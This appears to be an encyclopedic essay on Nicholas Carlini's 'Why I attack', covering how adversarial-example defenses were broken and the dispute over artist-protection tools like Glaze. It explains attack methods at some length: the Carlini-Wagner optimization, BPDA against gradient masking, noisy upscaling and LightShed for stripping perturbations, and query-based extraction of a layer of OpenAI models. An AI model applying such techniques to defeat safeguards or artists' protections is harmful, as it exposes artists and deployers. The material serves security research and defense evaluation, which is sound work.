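# Nicholas Carlini's "Why I attack" and the case for breaking machine-learning defenses

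## Broken defenses before the essay, 2016 to May 2024

Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, published the personal essay "Why I attack" in June 2024. Carlini is known for showing that other researchers' methods for protecting models against manipulation fail. Some people resented this and said that Carlini did not care about humanity, as Carlini recalled in an interview, Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). The essay, written in reply, mainly argues that people should look for useful work that they are unusually good at, and that for Carlini this work is attacking.

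Carlini had been breaking machine-learning defenses for eight years before writing "Why I attack." According to Carlini's biography, Carlini earned a degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018, then took a research post at Google Brain, later Google DeepMind. Carlini began the doctorate in conventional software security, spent a summer at Intel working on hardware defenses, and turned to neural networks partway through.

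### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

A neural network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still mislabel pictures that look the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. A defense is a change to a model or system meant to make such attacks fail. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack.

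That share is meaningful only with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may do and wants. Academic papers on defenses mostly assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's structure, its internal weights and the defense. These papers usually limit how much the attacker may change each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the limit is typically 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes. The attacker may want a particular wrong label or any wrong label.

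Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. David Wagner was Carlini's doctoral advisor. Their attack solves:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the change to it. ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 0 it counts the altered pixels, with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel. The function f is a loss that falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives x + δ the attacker's target label t. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner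 searched for the smallest c that worked.

They tried seven versions of f. The best one uses the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. It subtracts the logit of t from the highest logit among the other classes and replaces any negative result with zero.

The attack solves this minimization problem with gradient descent. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the quantity being minimized would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the quantity, recomputes the gradient and repeats, in this case up to 10,000 times. A simpler related attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), fixes the permitted change in advance and increases the model's error as much as it can within that limit. In a later essay, *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness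 of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) called the 2016 attack too complicated and said PGD was better because it was simpler.

An attack of this kind can show that a model is weak, but not that it is strong. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack was too poor to find one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

### Defensive distillation, 2016

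The first prominent defense that Carlini broke was defensive distillation, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. They trained one network, used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, and deployed the second. During training they divided the logits by a constant T, the "temperature", typically 100, and for deployment they set T back to 1. In their tests, the defense cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

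Two short papers with opposite conclusions appeared in July 2016. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also held against the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August they published their full attack, which succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried.

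The earlier tests missed this because of numerical rounding. Training at a temperature of 100 made the network's logits roughly a hundred times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size at 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. Logits that large give one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others probabilities so close to 0 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient rounds to zero as well, so an attack that follows it stops, even though adversarial examples still exist. This flaw is called gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradient that attacks use and so looks robust when it is not. Computing the loss from the logits, or dividing them by the temperature again before the last step, restored the gradient. The fast gradient sign method still failed after that correction, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

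Reviewers for a European security conference rejected the August paper, and their comments included the phrase "no real insights". By 2022 it was, by Carlini's count, the sixth most cited paper ever at a computer security conference. He attributed this mostly to lucky timing.

### The defenses of ICLR 2018

One broken defense might be an accident, so a survey of many is better evidence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The three researchers excluded two papers with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that considered only attackers who cannot see inside the model. They tested all nine that remained, each of which argued that its defense was robust to white-box attackers, who can see inside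 the model. Because they included every defense that qualified, the number they broke is evidence about the field and not just about which defenses they chose.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially, under the threat model given in each defense's paper.

The original tests had different flaws. Dhillon and colleagues switched off neurons at random, but tested with a single gradient step computed from a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step reduced accuracy to 0%. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random, and dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Buckman and colleagues recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros and added adversarial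 training, which teaches the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. They reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but a proper attack reduced it to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

Both defenses that withstood attack were forms of adversarial training. The stronger, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual limit on how much an attacker can change an image. Mądry's group had also run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

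### A worked example of gradient masking

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) before the image reaches the classifier. The rounding is meant to remove small malicious changes.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.38, the defense multiplies it by 7 to get 2.66, rounds that to 3, and passes 3/7, or 0.429, to the classifier. Brightening the pixel slightly, to 0.381, doesn't change what the classifier receives, so the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero. The same is true of nearly every other pixel. PGD steps in the direction of the gradient, so with a gradient of zero it stays where it started however many steps it takes, and the tester records an accuracy close to that on untouched images.

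Darkening the same pixel by 0.031, the usual allowance on CIFAR-10, lowers its brightness to 0.349. Seven times that is 2.44, which rounds to 2, so the classifier receives 2/7, or 0.286. The change of 0.031 has become a change of 0.143. For pixels near a boundary, the rounding makes the attacker's change more than four times larger, but the attack could not detect this.

A careful evaluator can notice the trouble without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list several signs:

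- An attack with many steps does no better than an attack with one.
- Attacks that never use the gradient beat attacks that do.
- Random sampling within the limit turns up errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate, or the attack still fails when there is no limit at all and the attacker could replace the whole picture.

They warn that the list may not catch every case.

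The fix is a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The evaluator keeps the rounding when computing the model's answer, but treats it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attack replaces the useless gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x). This approximation is only slightly wrong, since rounding changes a pixel by at most 1/14. The attack needs more steps than usual, but it makes progress. The evaluator then scores the finished image with the rounding on, because the model under test includes it.

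### Guidelines, and thirteen more defenses

In February 2019 a group that included Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and Papernot, the co-inventor of defensive distillation, put advice like this into guidelines titled *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advised researchers to compare single-step attacks with multi-step ones, try random noise and gradient-free attacks, remove parts of the defense and test again, and above all run an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. They called the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned that following them blindly would probably do harm.

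A year later Carlini wanted to know whether defenses had improved, and expected the answer to be "undeniably". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them. Most of the defenses added no robustness.

The team picked each of the thirteen papers because it clearly illustrated some idea, and picked only one where two seemed likely to fail alike, so breaking all thirteen defenses does not give a failure rate for the field. They did report every defense on their original list, so they did not drop any that resisted. They also wrote to all the defenses' authors beforehand, offering code or examples. One group never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

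Almost nobody ran adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In a companion post, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counted only three of the thirteen papers without one. The attacks were too weak, however. Some researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own. Others had maximized a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have failed. In several papers, researchers argued at length that their results did not come from masked gradients, but Carlini found that in every case they did.

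Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with existing tools, but no single strategy would have beaten every one, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is awkward for researchers who want a standard test, because the result depends on the skill and persistence of whoever runs the attack.

Few researchers persist in trying to break their own defenses because, as Carlini pointed out, someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers cannot be relied on to catch the flaws either. Each of the three conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defenses at a time, too many for the few people able to judge them, and some flawed ones got through by luck.

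### Where robust accuracy stands

These results are old, and the standard test has improved since. Most researchers now start with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that automatically checks whether its searches have converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces AutoAttack's rise to the 2019 checklist. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models from 2018 to 2024 on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit.

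The scores have risen slowly. Mądry's group scored 47% in 2018, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth, so the top score is somewhat higher. Even in 2018, an undefended network reached 95% on the same pictures when there was no attacker. In the January 2025 interview with Metacast, Carlini said that such measures had barely moved in four or five years.

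Adversarial training is still the method that best withstands adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change the model trained on, and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some other defenses have mathematical proofs, but their guarantees typically cover only changes smaller than a person could notice.

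### Sabre, 2024

Given that background, a large improvement should make a reader suspicious. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras that filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

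Some of the figures reported for Sabre could not be right. In a 6 May post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed to an accuracy above 60% on MNIST when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. That is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform gray square, so no model could tell the ten classes apart or exceed 10% accuracy. Sabre also scored higher under attack than without one on a speech-command dataset.

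The cause was a bug in the evaluation. Diallo and Patras had wrapped their filter in BPDA, a workaround for steps without a usable gradient. The filter already had a usable gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a worse one. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected the bug by changing one line of code, and robust accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

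Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and added to their code a rounding step that did not appear in their paper, with a smooth substitute meant to keep the gradient usable. The substitute had a bug that made the gradient point away from adversarial examples. Carlini changed one more line and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% again, though he had to train the model himself because they had not supplied theirs. Their third version, in late May, came with a trained model. It rounded values to eight levels, much as in the pixel example above, and appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and on again for scoring, and accuracy fell to 0%. The fourth version, on 4 June, had no rounding, and reversing the direction of the attack's steps reduced its accuracy to 4%.

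Carlini printed the authors' reply to an early draft in full. They objected to his use of GPT-4, a language model, to point out flaws in their paper. They explained the higher accuracy under attack by saying that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and so cleans up ordinary inputs as well. They granted that the reasoning about the gray square was "theoretically sound" but answered that no particular attack was guaranteed to find such a change. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and they considered designing an attack against Sabre outside their paper's scope.

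The point about the gray square is correct, and it counts against the Sabre team. A test that misses a change that certainly exists is too weak to support any claim about the defense. Their reading of "adaptive attack" would also mean that Sabre defends only against existing attacks, a limit the paper did not state. The account of who promised which code and when rests on private correspondence that only Carlini has described. The evidence for the code changes doesn't depend on that correspondence, because Carlini printed them.

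In the May post, Carlini wrote that he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones, work that had taken "nearly a quarter of my life". He offered dinner to anyone who broke the next one first. Several people he respected had argued against publishing the post, and he conceded that there might have been a more productive way to go about it.

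## The dispute over Glaze, June 2024

In June 2024, the same month he broke the fourth version of Sabre, Carlini and three colleagues published a test of tools that artists use to keep AI models from copying their work. Sabre was a research prototype, but Glaze, the best known of these tools, already had more than a million downloads.

Glaze comes from a University of Chicago lab led by computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), it began in 2022 when Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, emailed to ask whether Fawkes, the lab's tool for hiding faces from facial recognition, could protect drawings too. It could not, but Zhao joined an online meeting of artists and offered to help. At that meeting, the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski described searching for his own name and finding AI-generated imitations. Shawn Shan, a doctoral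 student, wrote the algorithm, and the lab released Glaze for free in March 2023.

The artists were worried about style mimicry, in which a forger fine-tunes an existing image generator, or trains it a little further, on a handful of an artist's pictures. The resulting model can produce pictures of anything in roughly that artist's style. The Glaze developers list the harms as lost commissions, poor copies that circulate under the artist's name, and discouraged students.

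### How a protective perturbation works

In image generators such as Stable Diffusion, a component called the encoder first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation. The generator is trained on these lists rather than on pixels, and learns to produce new ones. During fine-tuning, the forger adds the artist's name to every caption, so the model learns to associate the name with whatever the latent representations contain.

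A protective perturbation is a set of small changes to an image that should stop a model from learning from it. Glaze changes the picture so that the encoder's output resembles that of a different style. It ranks 50 preset styles by their distance from the artist's own and picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. It then makes a copy of the picture in the chosen style and runs the copy through the encoder. The result is the target, t. Glaze next solves:

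minimize ‖E(x + δ) − t‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

Here x is the original picture, δ the change to it and E the encoder. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, p is the difference the tool allows, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The first term moves the encoder's representation of the picture toward the target style, and the second keeps the change hard to see. In the developers' example, a realistic charcoal portrait looks unchanged to people, but a model may treat it as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. A forger who asks the model for the artist's style then gets a different style.

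This is close to the optimization problem in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack. A glazed picture is an adversarial example that the artist makes to target the forger's model. Two academic tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, use the same idea. Mist also targets the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth tries to maximize the errors of the part of the generator that removes noise.

### Testing the protections on ten artists

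Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested all three tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Tramèr had led the 2020 study of thirteen defenses. The team assumed that a forger could get only protected pictures but could do anything with them afterward.

The team chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They first used a standard script with no countermeasure, then tried four countermeasures. The simplest adds random noise to the pictures before training. Two others use an existing image model to redraw each picture, which replaces fine detail, including much of the perturbation, with plausible new detail. The more successful of these, "noisy upscaling", adds noise and then runs a model built for enlarging images. The fourth is more elaborate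 and needs access to the generator's internals, but it had no clear advantage.

Each fine-tuned model generated pictures of ten subjects, such as an astronaut riding a horse. Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work, judging quality and style separately. Each artist's score on either measure is the share of 50 votes that went to pictures from the model trained on protected art, so 50% means that the protection made no difference and a score near 0% means that it worked. With Glaze and noisy upscaling, one contemporary artist's imitations received 27 of the 50 votes on quality, and another's received only 6.

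The table gives the averages over all ten artists, with quality first and style second.

| Tool | No countermeasure | Noisy upscaling | Best of four countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22% / 31% | 39% / 42% | 57% / 51% |
| Mist | 9% / 19% | 43% / 44% | 62% / 53% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 12% / 22% | 45% / 44% | 57% / 52% |

Noisy upscaling removed most of the protection provided by all three tools, though people still slightly preferred the pictures made from unprotected art. The team's stronger claim, that the imitations were on average indistinguishable from those made with unprotected art, depends on the last column, where human judges picked the best of four attempts and that pick was compared with a single attempt made with unprotected art. A real forger can also choose among attempts, but scores above 50% do not mean that protected pictures train better models.

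Glaze also did worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to get around it. Under Hönig and colleagues' conversion, the original evaluation implied a score of at most 10%. Small differences between fine-tuning scripts probably caused the discrepancy. The script the Glaze developers shared appeared to use Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper listed version 2.1, and it produced poorer imitations even from unprotected art. As with many of the classifier defenses, the developers had tested against a weaker attack than one readily available.

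The judges were not artists. Most artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' limits, though a few agreed that the imitations of their own styles worked. The team answered that ordinary people buy art, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist sales. That is a fair answer about lost income, but it doesn't show whether people trained in art would accept the imitations.

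In 2023 a different group published IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's changes. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that their own tests with that group's code had exposed several limitations. One was that the method had little effect on work by artists who were not already famous enough to be in the generator's original training data. Noisy upscaling did not have that weakness, scoring 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

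### The artist has to go first

An artist cannot update the protection on a picture that other people have already downloaded, whereas the owner of a broken classifier can replace it, and the next attacker then has to beat the replacement. If an illustrator posts a glazed portfolio in 2023 and a better version of Glaze comes out in 2024, the illustrator can glaze the originals again and repost them. But a forger who saved the 2023 files, or finds them in an internet archive, can train on those instead.

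The artist therefore has to choose a perturbation that will work against every training method a forger might choose after seeing it. The team's most successful methods used techniques older than the tools. Hönig and colleagues concluded that even unskilled forgers could have bypassed the protections from the start, and that perturbations of this kind can never protect artists reliably.

New versions of Glaze and Mist appeared around the time the user study ended, and the team tried noisy upscaling on both. They used the work of one contemporary artist with a cartoon-like style, which Glaze 2.0 was supposed to protect better. The team judged the imitations to be still nearly perfect. This is weaker evidence than the main study because it covers only one artist and had no independent vote.

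The Glaze developers do not dispute the timing problem. They tell artists on their website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose work that is already online. They present it as a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up. On the same page, they say that screenshots, compression, resizing and added noise do not break Glaze. The study partly supports them on noise, which by itself raised Glaze's scores only from 22% to 30% on quality and from 31% to 35% on style. Most of the loss of protection came from the image model that redrew the picture afterward.

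### Whether imperfect protection is worth having

Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their results before publishing. The Glaze team replied publicly, first thanking them for their rigorous testing and advance notice. The team had built its own version of noisy upscaling and confirmed part of the result, finding a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0.

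The Glaze team's technical objection was that as the attack removes more of Glaze, it also destroys more of the artist's own detail, which is what the forger wants. They compared it to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. They found the loss worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast work, while smooth, flat-colored styles were easier to copy. They released Glaze 2.1, with short-term changes to resist the attack, and promised a stronger update later.

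The Glaze team then ran the code that Hönig and colleagues had used, which produced better images than their own version had, and added a correction to the top of the reply. They maintained that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and said that the attack's effect varies considerably between artists. The correction weakens the objection about image quality but does not eliminate it, because the user study also found large differences between artists.

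The larger disagreement was over what to do about a tool that can fail. The Glaze team took the paper's message to be that nobody should release a protection that might later break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. They answered that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful without any guarantee of future protection. They argued that because artists suffer harm every day, a tool can do much good even if someone eventually breaks it and the developers have to repair it. They said most artists understand this and will update their software and glaze their pictures again, and that the paper's authors "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience".

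Hönig and colleagues did not go quite that far. They urged people to develop other kinds of protection, and they warned that an insecure tool may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise hold back. The comparison with spam filters does not address that warning. When a spam filter fails, some junk gets through, but an update makes the filter fully useful again. An update to Glaze helps with new pictures, but it cannot protect old ones that a forger already has.

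Carlini gave his own answer in January 2025 in *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He called the artists' complaint entirely realistic and expected other professions to share it soon. He said the tool "literally can't hurt you" if you are an artist who will post the work anyway. He worried about cautious artists who would have kept their work offline, but post it because someone promises that it is safe, and are worse off a year and a half later when the training algorithms have changed. He compared such tools to encryption with a 70-bit key, which is short by modern standards. It delays an attacker and is better than no encryption, but it is the wrong choice for a secret that nobody must ever read. He said people should use the tools as long as they know what they are getting.

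That position is closer to the Glaze team's than the June 2024 exchange suggests. Both sides accept that the tool can fail and that some artists benefit from it anyway. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how many artists post work only because they trust Glaze, a factual question for which neither side offered a number.

Carlini's "can't hurt" is a little too generous, because the perturbations make the published art look worse. According to the Glaze site, the changes are most visible in art with flat colors and smooth backgrounds. The Glaze team also found noisy upscaling most effective on these styles, so the artists whose art is most visibly altered may get the least protection.

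Whether Glaze helps also depends on whom the artist fears. Carlini thought the likeliest threat was a large AI company that scrapes pictures but more or less follows the rules, and would not go out of its way to strip protections. A tool like Glaze might help against such a company, although a change in the company's training method could accidentally undo the protection. He did not think Glaze could stop someone who set out to copy artists. The developers designed it mainly to prevent people from fine-tuning a model on one artist's work, and someone who does that has chosen a specific target and has reason to try again if the first attempt fails.

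### LightShed and later tests

In early 2024 the Chicago lab had released a second tool, Nightshade, which is meant to damage models. It alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them draws the wrong thing, such as a chair when someone asks for a cat. By mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times combined.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked both tools using a different method from noisy upscaling. Anyone can run the tools on a clean picture and keep both versions, so the researchers could produce plenty of examples of what the tools add. They trained a neural network on these examples to reconstruct the perturbation in a picture. If the reconstruction contains enough of a pattern, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. It detected 99.98% of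 Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The researchers also demonstrated it on Glaze, and a single trained network could recognize perturbations from several tools.

Detection alone might suit many artists, because a company that found protected pictures could leave them out of its training data. But removing the protection defeats the tools, because the company can then train on the pictures. Glaze's developers also keep its source code private to make adaptive attacks harder, but LightShed gets around this precaution because it needs only the pictures that Glaze produces.

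LightShed works because the perturbations resemble one another. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes its success to the perturbations being more regular than the pictures that contain them, and explores less predictable designs. Forgers may not need a specially trained network. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models are enough, without any matched pairs of clean and protected pictures. If so, the timing problem applies here too, because removing old perturbations gets easier as general-purpose models improve.

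Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists must know they are still at risk, and a co-author, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, described the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses". The Chicago lab has kept working on its tools, and in March 2025 Chicago magazine reported that it was developing a combined version of Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 and advertises support for newer Nvidia graphics chips, but does not mention LightShed. Zhao was due to speak in Chicago in September 2026 on the lessons of deploying both tools. According to IEEE's announcement, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, the talk would cover work with artists, legislators, unions and lawyers.

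## What "Why I attack" argues, and the objections to it

The Sabre and Glaze teams disputed Carlini's findings, but the complaint that prompted "Why I attack" was about his character. On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025, Carlini said that the people who accused him of not caring about humanity were half right, because he had not chosen security to do the most good. He explained his reasons there and in Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, an interview recorded in August 2024, two months after the essay. The argument below comes from those interviews, not from the text of the essay.

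### Why Carlini does not build defenses

Carlini attacks systems mainly because it is fun. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that someone who set out to do the most good would probably become a doctor or study cancer. Carlini does not enjoy such work and could not make himself do it well. He told Latent Space that people who hate their jobs work from nine to five and then go home to whatever they like. Good research comes from people who are still thinking about a problem when they should be asleep.

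DeepMind's head of information security suggested that Latent Space ask Carlini why he does not want to build defenses. Carlini had written one because his doctoral thesis had to include a defense, but he did not enjoy it and never turned the chapter into a paper. He has since occasionally helped with other people's defense papers.

So the charge of selfishness is partly correct as a description. Carlini replies that enjoyment affects how well a person works, and therefore how much good they do.

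### Skill times importance

Carlini's rule is to choose the work for which your skill multiplied by its importance is greatest, provided the work does more good than harm.

The numbers in this table are invented. Skill runs from 0 to 10 and includes motivation. Importance can be negative if the work does harm.

| Work | Skill | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Building defenses | 3 | 5 | 15 |
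| Breaking defenses | 9 | 3 | 27 |

This person should break defenses, even though it is the least important of the three kinds of work. But if publishing attacks does more harm than good, its importance is negative, and greater skill makes the result worse. With an importance of −3, this person's skill of 9 gives a product of −27, while a beginner's skill of 2 gives only −6.

Suppose the person is unsure, and thinks the importance is +3 with probability p and −3 otherwise. The expected product is then:

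9 × [3p − 3(1 − p)] = 27(2p − 1)

The expected product is zero at p = 0.5 and reaches 20, the score for medicine, only when p is about 0.87. Someone who is 80% sure that attacks do good would expect a product of 16.2 and, by this rule, should go into medicine instead. The argument therefore depends heavily on the work being good on balance, and the rule doesn't help check whether it is.

Carlini treats whether a person's work helps or harms the world as a choice. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that anyone can bring a negative impact up to zero by doing nothing, and that he has little respect for people whose work makes the world worse. He applied a similar test to his employer after moving to Anthropic, which trains large language models, writing in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) that he would not work there if he thought such models were definitely bad for society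 on balance. That is a fairly weak test, since someone who is unsure whether the models are good or bad would pass it. He also told readers to bear in mind that he would gain financially if the models succeeded.

The importance of work can also change while a person's skill at it remains. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) restated the rule and applied it to his own specialty. He thought he was better at breaking image-classifier defenses than he had been ten years earlier, but that the world needed no more papers on the subject. In the invented numbers, his skill might have risen from 9 to 10 while the importance fell from 3 to 0.5, reducing their product from 27 to 5.

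The same post gives a stricter measure of a contribution, the number of months until somebody else would have published the same thing. This measure matters for an attacker as prolific as Carlini, who said in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that papers he had co-written had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined. He attributed this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to the defenses before other people did. If someone else would have broken a given defense four months later, Carlini's contribution was to keep other researchers from building on it during those four months. That can still be valuable in a young field, where, as he notes, habits form early and are hard to change later.

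### Why attacking is easier than defending

A defender has to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Carlini gave the example of a program that is perfect except for one line where the programmer forgot to check a size.

Suppose a program records the length of an incoming file as a 32-bit number. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and adding one makes it wrap around to zero. If a file's stated length is 4,294,967,296, the program sets aside no memory for it and then copies the contents over whatever data comes next. The program may run for years without trouble because ordinary users will practically never send a file of that length, but an attacker can send one every time.

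Machine learning is even harder to defend than other software. Carlini said that software engineers at least know the main classes of flaw, whereas people keep discovering new kinds of attack on models. A defender therefore also has to resist attacks that no one has thought of yet.

In slides for a talk, Carlini (2019) compared the odds that attackers face in different fields, crediting the comparison to David Evans. Cryptographers expect an attack to succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken if someone raises that to 2⁻¹²⁷. For computer systems, the two figures are 2⁻³², about one in four billion, and 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. For machine learning, they are one half and one, meaning that the best defenses stop about half of all attacks and a broken one stops none.

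Even a robust accuracy of 70%, near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, does little to stop an attacker who can try again. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that such an attacker would make four attempts and probably succeed once. If the attacker uses four different pictures and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

One objection is that breaking defenses is too easy to deserve much credit. Carlini said he took an hour or two to break Sabre, the defense in the 2024 IEEE proceedings, presumably far less time than Diallo and Patras spent building it. But the time an attack takes is a poor measure of its value. Carlini told Latent Space that you cannot know what is secure until you know what the best attacks are. Sabre's paper reported impossible scores, yet reviewers at a leading security conference accepted it, and it took a working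 attack to measure how robust the defense was.

A better version of the objection is that peer review drives talented people away from defense. The blogger jeybird248 argues in *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* that reviewers reject a defense that took a year if it fails to cover every conceivable threat, but readily accept a new attack that took three months. Several researchers told the blogger that they left defense work for this reason.

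That is anecdotal, and it does not describe research on image classifiers around 2020, when new defenses far outnumbered the people able to judge them. Another competent attacker would probably have helped that field more than another defense. The balance may well be different for language models, and Carlini's rule can't resolve that question because it is about what one person should do, not how a field should divide its effort.

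### Coordinated disclosure, and flaws nobody can fix

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. Carlini told Machine Learning Street Talk that security researchers disagreed about this in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some wanted to publish everything immediately, to pressure companies and keep other people from repeating the mistake. Others wanted to tell only the company responsible, because publishing a flaw could prompt people to exploit it.

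The field settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the responsible party some time before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. The delay gives the company time to protect its users. The deadline is equally important, because a company has little reason to fix a bug that no one else knows about.

The period can change with the circumstances. Project Zero allows only seven days if it finds that attackers are already using a flaw, since waiting no longer prevents the harm. The researchers who found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, gave Intel and other companies much longer than 90 days. The flaws were unusually hard to fix, and Carlini thought there was good evidence that criminals would not soon find them independently.

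Carlini followed the custom with an attack published in March 2024, in which he and his colleagues copied one layer of several OpenAI language models by sending them queries. He asked OpenAI for permission first, and lawyers at both Google and OpenAI had to agree. The attack relied on customers being able to push the model toward particular words and see the probabilities it gave to words. The team told every company they knew to be vulnerable and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI stopped showing the probabilities to customers who were pushing the model toward particular words.

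Some customers were unhappy to lose this, but Carlini was pleased that OpenAI had made the change anyway. He told Latent Space that attacks on ordinary software had changed how engineers design processors, databases and the internet. OpenAI's change was one of the first times that an attack on a machine-learning model had led a company to make its product less useful.

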